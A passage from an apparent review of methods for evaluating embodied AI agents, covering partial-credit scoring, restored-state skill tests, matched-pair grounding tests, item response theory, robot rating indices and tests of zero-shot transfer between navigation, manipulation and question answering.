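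| Place the object | 14.8% | 29.1% |

Each value in the right-hand column is a left-hand score divided by the one above it, so the value for placing is 14.8/50.9, or 29.1%. These values show that the robot usually found the destination once it had the object and that placing was its main weakness. Yenamandra and colleagues also report a partial success score of about 48%, the average of the left-hand column. A robot that never finds the object loses credit for all four stages, so this average gives early skills more weight than late ones.

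The right-hand column has a less obvious flaw, because different robots bring different episodes to the later stages. Suppose two robots are equally good at placing objects. Each succeeds 80% of the time in tidy homes and 20% of the time in cluttered ones. They attempt 50 episodes of each kind, but Robot A often gets lost in clutter:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy episodes that reach placing | 50 | 50 |
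| Cluttered episodes that reach placing | 10 | 50 |
| Successful placements | 40 + 2 = 42 | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| **Placing score** | 42/60 = **70%** | 50/100 = **50%** |

Robot A appears better at placing only because it dropped out of the hard episodes. If its navigation improved, its placing score would fall. There are also fewer episodes left in which to measure placing. Yenamandra and colleagues ran 20 trials of each of two systems on a real robot, and only six trials of each reached the placing stage. One system placed the object in three of its six and the other in four, which is far too few trials to tell which was better at placing.

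### Partial credit in the BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework, gives partial credit for the final state of the home. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that an episode's score is the fraction of its goal conditions that hold at the end. The Q-score averages these scores over the versions of each task, then over tasks. If the goal is to have three cans in the bin, a robot that puts two there scores 2/3, with no extra credit for picking up the third and carrying it to the bin.

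The 2025 winner had a Q-score of 0.260 and completed 12.4% of its episodes. In 2026 the second-placed system, described in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), scored 0.615 and completed 41.2%. Its incomplete episodes therefore contributed about 0.20 to its score, so it met roughly 35% of the goal conditions in those episodes. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports slightly higher figures, 0.641 and 45.4%, but on the public test episodes.

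The 2025 and 2026 results are not directly comparable because the organisers raised the number of tasks from 50 to 100 and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. Larchenko and colleagues, who won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026, give a closer comparison. Their learned policy improved from 0.260 to 0.371 on the 50 tasks common to both years.

A Q-score shows progress that a success rate misses, but it doesn't identify a skill. A robot that leaves the last can on the floor may have failed to see it, reach it or remember it. The value of partial credit also depends on how the designers wrote each goal. When Wei, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran two of the tasks in *ManiUnit*, their best system's Q-score and success rate at turning on a radio were both 24%, because there was nothing to complete halfway. At picking up trash, its Q-score was 26% and its success rate was 12%.

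Partial credit can also change which robot ranks higher. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (2024) reports that in the real-robot round of the 2023 HomeRobot challenge, an entry from UniTeam scored higher than a baseline trained by reinforcement learning on partial success (100.0% to 86.7%) but lower on full success (33.3% to 66.6%). The percentages suggest that each had only a few runs, so the result is weak evidence about which robot was better.

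### Starting in the middle

Researchers can compare how well robots place objects by starting every robot from the same set of states, with the object already in the gripper. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavior-Skill* for the 50 tasks of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge. They replayed recordings of people operating the robot up to the moment a skill began, saved the complete state of the simulator, and loaded it for each policy they tested. The policy then had to meet a success condition written for that skill alone, within twice the time the person took.

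Testing each skill separately revealed abilities that the full-task scores missed. The VLA π0.5 had a Q-score of 0% at both washing a baseball cap and cooking hot dogs, but when it started each skill from a restored state, it completed 80% and 69% of the skills in those tasks, respectively. Making microwave popcorn takes eight skills, and in the full run the policy got only as far as the fifth, so that run provided no evidence about the last three.

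Restored states are also biased, because a person has left the robot well positioned for what comes next. A robot's own earlier actions may leave it too far to one side or with its arm at an awkward angle. Wei and colleagues measured the effect of such changes across 21 types of skill from the same 50 tasks. One policy, StarVLA-GR00T, succeeded 63.5% of the time from the original states, 51.3% after they shifted the robot's base, and 28.2% after they changed the angles of its arm or torso joints. A second policy's success rate fell by a similar proportion.

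A skill score can suggest much better performance on whole tasks than a system achieves. On the two tasks above, Wei and colleagues trained a policy that completed 78.7% of individual manipulation skills, averaged over original and altered starting states. When they combined it with a navigation policy and a planner that switched between the two, the full system completed 18.0% of its episodes. This was still a large improvement on the 4.0% completed by a policy trained on whole tasks.

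A better set of starting states would come from robots as well as people. Researchers could let several agents perform the early stages, save the resulting states, and start every agent from each saved state. Robots A and B would then face the same mixture of tidy and cluttered homes, and some of the awkward positions that robots get into.

### Testing decisions separately

Some agents make their decisions in distinct steps, and researchers can test each step with correct inputs. The best-known example is the Embodied Agent Interface, which Li, Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It has 438 household tasks in two environments. Take the instruction "put the cup away". The benchmark tests four modules:

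- **Goal interpretation** turns the instruction into conditions that a program can check, such as the cup being in the cupboard and the cupboard being closed.
- **Subgoal decomposition** lists the states on the way there: cupboard open, cup in hand, cup in cupboard, cupboard closed.
- **Action sequencing** produces the commands, such as walking to the cupboard and opening it.
- **Transition modelling** states what each command requires and what it changes. Opening the cupboard, for example, requires a free hand.

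If a model forgets that the cupboard should be closed, its plan would fail in an ordinary test, and the cause might be unclear. In a modular test, the error lowers the model's score for goal interpretation, but the model can still do well at action sequencing because the sequencing test supplies the correct goal.

This helps to diagnose planning, but the tasks contain no images, so the scores don't measure whether an agent would recognise the cup. The approach also requires an agent that produces these outputs, and a VLA that turns images directly into motions may never output a goal or a list of subgoals. The format suits some task families better than others. "The robot is in the kitchen" works as a goal condition for navigation, but the aim of a question is to learn something about the world, which may not involve changing it.

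Researchers can also measure a module by replacing it with a perfect one. Yenamandra and colleagues did this for perception by replacing an object detector's output with the simulator's own outlines of each object. The success rate rose from 0.4% to 14.8% for a robot with learned skills, and from 0.4% to 5.1% for one with hand-written rules. Perception was a serious weakness in both, but the same change helped the rule-based robot less because it was worse at navigating and placing objects. The gain therefore depends on the whole system and doesn't measure perception alone.

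### Matched pairs

In a matched pair, two episodes are the same except for one detail. Wei and colleagues built such pairs for picking up objects. They kept the robot's starting pose, the instruction and the target object the same, and either moved the target, changed its colour or added a distracting object nearby. Four policies each made 35 attempts per condition. Moving the target lowered their success rates by 17 to 51 percentage points, while the other changes lowered them by at most 11 points.

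The correct response in these pairs is always to pick up the same object, so, like reworded instructions, they can't show whether a policy understands language. A test of that must vary a detail that changes what the agent should do, as Fei and colleagues' goal replacements and IQUAD V1's randomised rooms do.

The same idea can provide a test for navigation, manipulation and question answering. A room contains a red mug and a blue mug, one by the window and one by the door, and the agent starts where it can see both. Combining two arrangements (red by the window or red by the door) with two words ("red" or "blue") gives four episodes. When the word is "red", the navigation instruction is "go to the red mug", the manipulation instruction is "pick up the red mug", and the question is "is the red mug by the window or by the door?" A fixed arm needs both mugs within reach, so for that case they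 stand at opposite ends of one table.

The score should depend on which mug the agent chooses, since a clumsy robot may understand the word perfectly well. In navigation, the choice is the mug the agent stops beside. In manipulation, it is the first mug the gripper touches, and in EQA it is the place named in the answer. The agent passes a group of four episodes only if all four choices are correct:

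$$\text{grounding score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_{i1}\, c_{i2}\, c_{i3}\, c_{i4}$$

Here *M* is the number of groups, and each *c* is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. An ordinary success rate would give half marks to several agents that understand nothing:

| What the agent does | Correct choices | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the mug by the window | 50% | 0% |
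| Treats "red" as "by the window" and "blue" as "by the door" | 50% | 0% |
| Always chooses the red mug | 50% | 0% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 6.25% |
| Connects each word to the right mug | 100% | 100% |

Sometimes the choice will be unclear, for instance because the arm gets stuck before it touches anything. It is better to report the score as a range, counting unclear choices as wrong at the lower end and as right at the upper end. Leaving those groups out would bring back the problem of Robot A, whose score benefited from the episodes it dropped out of, and simply counting them as wrong would mix grounding with motor skill. Suppose an agent is tested on 100 groups in navigation and passes 70, makes a wrong choice in 20, and leaves 10 unclear. Its score is 70–80%. If the figures for manipulation are 40, 15 and 45, its score there is 40–85%. The ranges overlap, so the results wouldn't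 show that the agent grounds language worse when it uses its arm. Researchers could narrow the second range by using mugs that are easier to reach.

The same structure works for "left" and "right", as long as the designers specify whose left they mean. Testing for absent objects is harder. If the red mug is missing, the right response is to report this, which is easy in EQA but impossible for a VLA that can only output motions. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the arm made a mistake by closing on empty air, but it also had no way to report that the dressing was missing.

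The test is limited to the words it uses, so object names and relations such as "behind" would need their own groups. Choosing between two visible mugs is also much easier than finding one in an unfamiliar house. And an agent could score 90% in all three task families without having one shared skill, if it had learned the colour words separately for each.

### Who decides what counts as a skill?

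Most skill lists are made by hand, and researchers divide up the same behaviour differently. Ma and colleagues found 34 kinds of skill in the demonstrations for the 50 BEHAVIOR tasks, while Wei and colleagues found 21 in the same demonstrations, leaving out navigation and merging some actions that serve a single purpose. For example, if a robot pushes a board game to the edge of a bed to grasp it, Wei and colleagues count the push as part of picking up. Neither list is wrong, but a robot that is bad at pushing could get a lower "pick up" score on Wei and colleagues' list than on Ma and colleagues' list.

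Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A2Eval*, tried to derive the list from existing tests. They took 24,519 examples from ten benchmarks that ask vision-language models about images and videos. One instance of Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed a set of dimensions, and another instance criticised it for overlaps, gaps and imbalance until the set stopped changing. Several instances of GPT-4o then voted on which dimension each example belonged to. To reduce repetition, Zhang and colleagues grouped similar examples within each dimension and kept up to 500 that were spread across the groups:

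| Dimension | Examples before | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and object grounding | 6,218 | 500 |
| Scene and action understanding | 1,864 | 500 |
| Spatial and geometric reasoning | 10,565 | 500 |
| Quantities and numbers | 3,185 | 500 |
| What objects can be used for | 773 | 500 |
| Physical and causal reasoning | 366 | 366 |
| Decisions and task planning | 1,104 | 500 |
| Changes in a scene over time | 425 | 425 |

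They give the total kept as 3,781, although the rows add up to 3,791. Another 19 examples fitted no dimension.

The new balance changed some rankings. Spatial questions made up 43% of the original pool and physical reasoning only 1.5%. On the full pool, Qwen2.5-VL-72B beat Qwen3-VL-30B, 51.1% to 48.4%. On the smaller set it lost, 54.8% to 61.5%, largely because it was much worse at physical reasoning and planning. An overall score therefore depends on how many questions of each type the designers include.

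It is less clear whether the new ranking is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared both rankings of 13 models with human ratings of the models' written action plans. The rank correlation was 0.85 for the new ranking and 0.83 for the old one, a very small difference for 13 models. The raters also used eight criteria that matched the eight dimensions, so their ratings did not independently test whether those were the right dimensions.

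The dimensions came from language models sorting questions by apparent topic, not from evidence about how abilities divide. Human experts mostly agreed with the labels (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.78), so the categories are understandable, but this agreement doesn't show that spatial reasoning and physical reasoning are separate abilities in the models being evaluated, or that each is a single ability. A hand-made list of categories has the same weakness.

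The word "spatial" can refer to different skills. A model needs only a rough idea of where a mug and a plate are to answer whether the mug is to the left of the plate. A robot needs to know the mug's distance and orientation precisely enough to close its gripper around it. A vision-language model could answer the question without being able to judge distances, and a robot arm could grasp the mug without any concept of "left".

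The evidence on whether the two go together is weak. In *EmbodiedBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest spatial score in EB-ALFRED, where the simulator performs the grasp. In EB-Manipulation, where the model had to specify the arm's movements, it came fifth of the seven proprietary models on the spatial group, with 22.9% against 35.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a gap of only six episodes out of 48. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement between spatial planning and robotics, with Gemini 3.7 Flash the best of 22 models at both. But it tested both with multiple-choice questions and didn't require a robot to grasp anything, so the agreement may reflect a general ability to answer such questions.

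Even within manipulation, one label can cover very different levels of difficulty. Ma and colleagues found that the same π0.5 policy succeeded at "open door" 9% of the time when making popcorn and 78% when cooking hot dogs. For "place in", success ranged from 15% with shoes and a rack to 88% with hot dogs. Given this variation, a shared label is poor evidence that answering a question and grasping an object use the same ability. Better evidence would be that agents that do well at one also tend to do well at the other, or that training on one improves the other.

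## Can skills be inferred from patterns of success and failure?

Testing a skill directly usually requires new episodes, but most published results are success rates on whole tasks. We can still infer something about separate skills from those rates if the tasks combine the skills in different ways. Suppose an agent follows directions well but often fails to put a bowl on a plate. Both tasks require understanding language, so the weakness is more likely to be in grasping objects. Statistical models use this reasoning to estimate each skill.

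### Three scores and three unknown skills

Take an agent with unknown success rates of *g* for grounding, *w* for movement and *h* for grasping, which again fail independently. Besides navigation and tabletop manipulation, researchers give it a clearing task, in which the robot drives up to whatever is on the floor and picks it up. This needs movement and grasping but no language. The agent scores 81% on navigation, 45% on tabletop manipulation and 45% on clearing:

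$$g\,w = 0.81 \qquad g\,h = 0.45 \qquad w\,h = 0.45$$

Multiplying the first two scores and dividing by the third cancels *w* and *h*:

$$g^2 = \frac{0.81 \times 0.45}{0.45} = 0.81, \qquad g = 0.9$$

So *w* = 0.81/0.9 = 0.9 and *h* = 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. The agent's weakness is grasping, although nobody tested grasping on its own.

Without the clearing task, many answers fit the scores equally well:

| *g* | *w* | *h* | Navigation | Tabletop manipulation | Clearing |
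|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 81% | 45% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 81% | 45% | 45% |
| 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 81% | 45% | 36% |

Mobile manipulation, which needs all three skills, could replace the clearing task. If the agent succeeded at it 40.5% of the time, dividing that rate by the navigation score would again give *h* = 0.5. EQA would help less because it adds another unknown along with its score, namely the ability to work out an answer from what the agent has seen.

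Real tests don't give such exact percentages. In 20 trials of each task, this agent would typically succeed about 16, 9 and 9 times, but chance could easily produce 16, 7 and 11, and the formula would put *g* at 0.71. Counts of 16, 11 and 7 would give 1.12, which is impossible for a probability. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 1 for *g* and from 0.35 to 0.72 for *h*. Researchers would need more than 800 trials of each task to estimate *g* to within 5 percentage points.

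Correlated failures bias the estimates no matter how many trials are run. Suppose dim light affects both recognition and grasping, so that whenever the agent chooses the wrong object, its grasp would have missed anyway. Because these failures overlap, tabletop success rises from 45% to 50%, and the formula gives 0.95 for grounding, 0.85 for movement and 0.53 for grasping. The light had no effect on movement, yet the movement estimate is off by as much as the grounding estimate. A mobile manipulation test could in principle reveal the error, since the agent would succeed 45% of the time and the estimates predict 43%, but detecting such a small gap would take thousands of trials.

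The formula also assumes every skill is necessary. Suppose the robot can scoop an object up against its other arm when a grasp fails, and this works 60% of the time. It then lifts the object with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8. Both tasks that involve handling would succeed 72% of the time, and the formula would give *h* = 0.8. That is a fair estimate for objects the robot can scoop, but far too high for a coin lying flat on a table.

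### Ability and difficulty

A single percentage for grasping is too simple in any case, because a robot that can lift mugs may be hopeless with coins. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, deals with this by giving each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty β on the same scale. In its simplest form, the probability of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

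The probability of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 88% when ability is 2 units higher, and 12% when it is 2 units lower. Researchers estimate all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the observed successes and failures. Some versions add a discrimination parameter for each task, which sets how sharply the probability of success rises with ability.

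Item response theory (IRT) can compare systems that took different tests, as long as something connects the tests, such as a system that took both. If system A passed most of an easy test and system B failed most of a hard one, a third system's results on both tests would show how much of the gap between A and B comes from the tests.

The fitted "ability" and "difficulty" values are less specific than their names suggest. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which fits this formula to results from AI agents, notes that a task's difficulty may also reflect how strictly it is graded or how familiar it is, and that an agent's ability may include the quality of its tools and harness. The fitted values separated successes from failures well, giving a randomly chosen success a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure 93.7% of the time, though only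 for pairs of agents and tasks that had already been observed.

A single ability score per system also doesn't measure separate skills. Some versions of IRT estimate several abilities, but the estimates still depend on which other systems are in the data, so adding new agents can change the estimates for old ones. This is awkward because the agents in this field change every few months.

### Profiles from annotated demands

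Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, estimated each agent's skills from its own results and the demands of each task, without using other agents' results. Their model, which they call a measurement layout, specifies how demands and skills combine to produce success or failure.

They tried it on Animal-AI, a simulated 3D arena where an agent has to find and reach a reward, in tasks adapted from experiments on animals and children. The data came from 68 entrants to a competition, about whose design they knew nothing, and 69 of the simpler tasks. They annotated each task with the size of the reward, its distance, and its direction from the agent. In slightly simplified notation, the model is

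$$P = (1-n)\;\sigma\!\left(N - d\left(1 + \tfrac{b}{2}\right) + r\,x\right)\;\sigma(V - s) \;+\; n\,\nu$$

σ is the same S-shaped function as in IRT. *N* is the agent's navigation ability and *d* is the distance to the reward. *b* is 0 for a reward in front of the agent, 0.5 for one at the side and 1 for one behind. *V* is visual ability, and *s* is higher for smaller rewards. *r* is the agent's tendency to turn left or right, which helps or hurts depending on *x*, the side the reward is on. The noise level *n* mixes in a constant, ν, for behaviour that the demands don't explain.

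An entrant called Juohmaru, for example, had an estimated navigation ability of 2.5. For a centred reward at distance 4, the navigation part of the formula is 0.18 if the reward is in front of the agent and 0.03 if it is behind, because a reward behind the agent counts as 1.5 times as far away. The formula multiplies the two skill terms, as in the three-task calculation, because an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from being able to move. A layout can add the terms instead where one skill can make up for another.

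The profiles distinguish agents with similar success rates. Two entrants, ocorcoll-AI and cocel, succeeded 39% and 36% of the time. The estimates for ocorcoll-AI were 1.65 for navigation and 0.31 for vision, and those for cocel were 0.25 and 1.07. The uncertainty was large, with standard deviations of 0.90 for ocorcoll-AI's navigation and 0.51 for cocel's vision, so 69 tasks were barely enough to estimate two abilities.

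Burden and colleagues tested prediction by hiding a random 20% of the tasks and estimating each profile from the rest, repeating this 15 times. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The layouts predicted outcomes better than each agent's average success rate did for agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time. For an agent that nearly always succeeds or fails, the average already predicts well. The hidden tasks came from the same set as the others, so the test covered new combinations of distance, size and direction but not new kinds of task.

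Nobody knew the true skills of the competition entrants, so the team also ran a blind test. One group invented 30 artificial agents with known skills and simulated their results on O-PIAAGETS, a set of Animal-AI tasks. These tasks test object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. The other group used the model to try to infer the skills from the results. Burden and colleagues judged the resulting descriptions of the agents correct in about 75% of cases. The model was good at finding a single weakness in an otherwise able agent, and it predicted success on unseen tasks better than the agents' averages did.

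The model failed to identify "fraudsters", agents that appeared to understand object permanence because they went to the place where they had last seen the reward. Another agent had object permanence only in tasks with cups, but the model had no variable for the type of task. Because the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms, the model inferred that the agent lacked object permanence and struggled with platforms. The typical error for object permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13 across the 13 agents built only from features in the model and 0.28 across all 30 agents. A layout can only detect the weaknesses and shortcuts its designers have thought of. For instance, an EQA layout with no term for guessing could attribute lucky guesses to good vision.

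### Demand scales

Animal-AI's demands are easy to measure because the arena records distances and sizes. For tasks without such measurements, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for 18 demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and spatial reasoning. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 (the highest level). Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with a consensus of five people.

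They then tested 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but would score below 40% if the test contained many more of the hardest ones. Its ability would still be 4.3, because ability depends on how success changes with demand, not on the mix of questions.

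The ratings also helped to predict which questions a model would get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor for each model on the 18 demands and an estimate of how hard the answer is to guess. They measured the probability that the predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The average was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions directly did as well on familiar tasks, but scored 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. The fall to 0.75 matters for embodied agents because moving from navigation to manipulation is a bigger change than moving between text benchmarks.

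All of these questions were text, and most made no spatial demands. *Scales++* (2025) has since used similar ratings to choose small subsets of test questions, which would be valuable in robotics, where trials are slow. But a language model can't determine from the text "put the cup on the shelf" whether the cup's handle faces the gripper. An embodied version would also need physical measurements: the number of similar objects nearby for grounding, the length and width of the route for movement, and the space around the object for grasping. A simulator could supply these automatically.

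### A common scale for robot benchmarks

Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, applied item response theory to four simulated manipulation benchmarks: LIBERO and SimplerEnv, which use one robot arm, and RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo, which use two. They combined 395,092 trials by 44 systems on 212 test cases. Each system has a general capability μ, each test case a difficulty β, and each system an offset γ for how much better or worse it does on a particular benchmark:

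$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\mu + \gamma - \beta}{173.7}$$

*P* is the expected score, which includes partial credit on three of the benchmarks. The constant puts the ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds by ten, so a system rated 400 points above a task has an expected score of 91%. The best system in the data, WALL-OSS-1.0-lite from October 2026, was rated 500 points above RT-1 from 2022, giving it about 18 times the odds of success on any given task. RoboDojo's median task was about 1,200 times as difficult as LIBERO's.

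Twenty-five systems ran at least two of the benchmarks, and their results link the benchmarks to one another. To test these links, Yang and colleagues hid all of a system's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results on the others. The predicted mean score was off by 6.8 percentage points on average, compared with 11.9 for a guess based on how other systems did on the same tasks. So a robot's results on some manipulation benchmarks help predict its results on others.

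They transfer much less between one-arm and two-arm robots. RoboDojo results cut the error in predicting RoboTwin 2.0 from 18.5 to 8.3 points, but LIBERO results made the error larger, at 12.9 points compared with 10.1 for the simple guess. The largest error was for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO. The model predicted 58% from the system's other results, but the version fine-tuned for LIBERO scored 97%. The scale had treated differently fine-tuned versions as one system because the benchmarks could not be connected otherwise.

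To separate a benchmark's difficulty from systems' skill at it, Yang and colleagues assume that a group of reference systems is, on average, as good at each benchmark as its general capability implies. This assumption is impossible to test, because the predicted scores would be the same if every LIBERO task were 100 points harder than estimated and every system were also 100 points better at LIBERO than at other benchmarks. The claim that RoboDojo is 1,200 times as difficult as LIBERO therefore rests on this assumption as well as on the trials.

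The model's prediction errors hint at separate skills. Three language models that controlled the robots through a fixed harness scored 12 points higher than predicted on RoboDojo's open-ended tasks and 4 points higher on its memory tasks. They scored 7 points lower than predicted on precision tasks and 9 points lower on long ones. For the other systems, these differences were below one point. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that three agents on one benchmark are weak evidence, but the pattern shows how a single rating can hide strengths and weaknesses that nearly cancel out.

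### The Robot Intelligence Index

The Robot Intelligence Index is another rating on a 400-point scale. Playground, a company that sells evaluations of robot models, publishes it and therefore has a commercial interest in the attention it receives. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark:

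$$\frac{P(\text{A outscores B})}{P(\text{B outscores A})} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

*R* is a system's rating. The formula looks like that of Yang and colleagues, but it compares two systems rather than a system and a task. A robot could be very likely to outscore its rivals on a benchmark where all of them usually fail.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led the index with 2,051 points, about 800 more than π0, the leader in October 2024. Its odds of outscoring π0 were therefore about 100 to 1. The best system's odds against π0 had doubled roughly every five months over two years, but every five weeks since September 2026. On the five benchmarks Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in three months.

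Most of the recent jump came from general-purpose models that write code to control the robot. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the record by 281 points in eight days and took the top two places. Dedicated robot models kept improving at about the same rate as before.

Since these models control robots through code, one would expect their ratings to follow their coding skill. Across 21 language models, the rank correlation between the index and average performance on 13 coding benchmarks was 0.81. Playground then fitted a trend to the 13 models that came out before October and compared newer ones with it. It also repeated the comparison with a general intelligence index added to the coding scores:

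| Model | Points above the coding trend | Points above the trend for coding and general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 382 | 362 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (rated on one robot benchmark) | 237 | 198 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 190 | 186 |

The 382 points mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of beating any given rival were about nine times what would be expected from its coding scores. Better coding alone doesn't account for this. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose from 79 to 86 and the robot rating rose by 317 points. Between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose much more, from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points.

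Playground suggests that the gap arose because developers have begun to fine-tune their models for robots, but it acknowledges that public results can't identify the cause. Better image understanding or more persistent correction of mistakes could also produce the gap. The 0.81 correlation is ambiguous too. Coding and robot control may share an ability, or newer and larger models may simply be better at both for separate reasons. Some correlation is also built into the test, because the models act by writing code.

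A single rating can't settle such questions because agents with equal ratings, like those with equal success rates, can have opposite weaknesses. A rating also depends on which benchmarks are in the index. Playground also reports some results by type of task. On precision tasks, it found no measurable progress between August 2025 and August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds within three months. This suggests that the weakness in precision that Yang and colleagues found in earlier language models may not last. But precision tasks also require the robot to find and choose the right object, so the rise may not come from better precision alone.

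A model with a high chance of beating its rivals may not yet be dependable. On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, a test with real robots, the best language model fully completed one in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in model use. Playground estimates that another year of progress at the pace since September would raise the completion rate to about nine in ten, with each task taking roughly 3 minutes and costing $12. At the slower pace of the past two years, the rate would reach only about a quarter. The higher estimate therefore depends heavily on less than three months of data.

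### What the data must contain

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) rates language-model agents across ten games and scores each game on the skills it demands. These skill profiles can show that a high-rated agent keeps losing the games that demand memory. The framework also plays extra matches only between agents whose order is still uncertain, which saved about 62% of episodes in eight of the games. A robotics index could use the same approach for navigation and manipulation tasks, although a task's skill scores would still be judgements about what it demands.

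Methods that compare systems need many systems and enough trials whose outcomes are uncertain. Yang and colleagues found that 1% of the trials on RoboDojo was enough to rank the systems almost as the full set did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. LIBERO needed half of its trials, partly because it has fewer per system and partly because most are successes, which do little to distinguish the systems. A measurement layout can work with a single agent, but it needs many annotated tasks near the difficulty at which that agent starts to fail.

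The demands must also vary independently, or the estimates will mix their effects, as happened with cups and platforms. If every episode with a complicated instruction also involves a small object, no statistical method can distinguish poor language understanding from poor grasping. Designers can prevent this by pairing both simple and complicated instructions with both large and small objects.

Above all, the tests must have systems in common. Both robot ratings cover physical robot control, and neither publication reports results for embodied question answering. Extending the ratings to all three task families would require many systems with scores in each, but only a few models, such as Uni-NaVid and Qwen-VLA, cover more than one. Thirteen shared systems only weakly connected one-arm and two-arm manipulation, so a handful would be a poor basis for connecting manipulation to navigation.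 Even a strong correlation across hundreds of systems could arise without any ability transferring between tasks, because the best-funded developers train heavily on all of them.

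## How can zero-shot transfer between tasks be tested?

To find out whether an ability transfers, researchers have to control what an agent learns and then test it on something else. The zero-shot test that Francis and colleagues proposed, with no training in between, rests on the idea that a model that can ground language "should be as capable at manipulation as it is at navigation". Taken literally, that is too strict for an agent with a clumsy gripper. Narrower tests are possible, but researchers use the word "transfer" for three different things:

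- **Concept transfer:** the agent has practised both tasks, but it met a certain word, such as "red", in only one of them. The test uses the word in the other.
- **Whole-task transfer:** the agent has never practised the target task.
- **Adaptation:** the agent gets some practice or a few demonstrations of the target task before the test.

Concept transfer and whole-task transfer can be zero-shot. Adaptation can't, because it measures how quickly an agent learns the target task.

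### Withholding words from one task

The clearest test of concept transfer is from Chaplot, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning*, who trained one agent to follow instructions and answer questions. They withheld two words from each task:

| Task | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 42 without "red" or "pillar", such as "Go to the torch" | 28 with "red" or "pillar", such as "Go to the red pillar" |
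| Questions | 21 without "blue" or "torch", such as "What color is the tall pillar?" | 8 with "blue" or "torch", such as "What color is the torch?" |

No training instruction involved going to anything red, so the agent had to use what it had learned about the word "red" from the questions.

The agent was in a single room with five objects, in a simulator based on the video game Doom. It could move forward, turn left or right, or give an answer. In the easy setting, it started at a fixed spot with all five objects in view. In the hard setting, the agent and the objects were in random places, so it often had to look around first. An instruction episode ended when the agent reached any object, so picking one at random would succeed about 20% of the time.

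Chaplot and colleagues compared their model with four existing ways of combining words and images, and with two baselines that received only the text or only the images. They trained every model on both tasks together. In the easy setting, many of the baselines reached nearly 100% accuracy in training, but they did badly on the withheld words:

| Setting | Extra labels in training | Instructions: new model | Instructions: best baseline | Questions: new model | Questions: best baseline |
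|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | no | 86% | 33% | 53% | 33% |
| Easy | yes | 96% | 35% | 58% | 33% |
| Hard | no | 86% | 29% | 38% | 33% |
| Hard | yes | 82% | 39% | 59% | 33% |

The text-only baseline, which never saw the room, scored 33% on questions in every setting, and no other baseline beat it. Chaplot and colleagues attribute the failure to how an ordinary network learns words. If "torch" appears only in instructions, the network associates the word with walking, so when asked a question about a torch, it keeps walking and never answers.

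The structure of the new model makes this harder. It has one image channel for each word, and the "torch" channel learns to mark where torches are. To follow an instruction, the agent goes to the marked place. To answer "What color is the torch?", the model checks which other channels are active at that place and answers "red" if the "red" channel is. Both tasks use the same "torch" channel, so the agent can use what it learns about torches in one task to do the other. This worked for 13 descriptive words, but giving every word its own channel would be awkward for ordinary language.

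The 53-point gap between 86% and 33% measures this design's advantage over other designs. A comparison with the same model trained on one task alone better shows how much the agent learned about one task from the other. In the easy setting, that model scored 63% on instructions and 31% on questions, so training on both tasks added 23 and 22 points.

A score of 63% is surprisingly high for an agent that has never encountered "red" or "pillar". The wording of the test may explain it, because 25 of the 28 test instructions also contain a familiar descriptive word. The exceptions are "pillar", "red object" and "red pillar". An agent told to go to the red torch can find it by looking for any torch. Putting a green torch next to the red one would prevent this.

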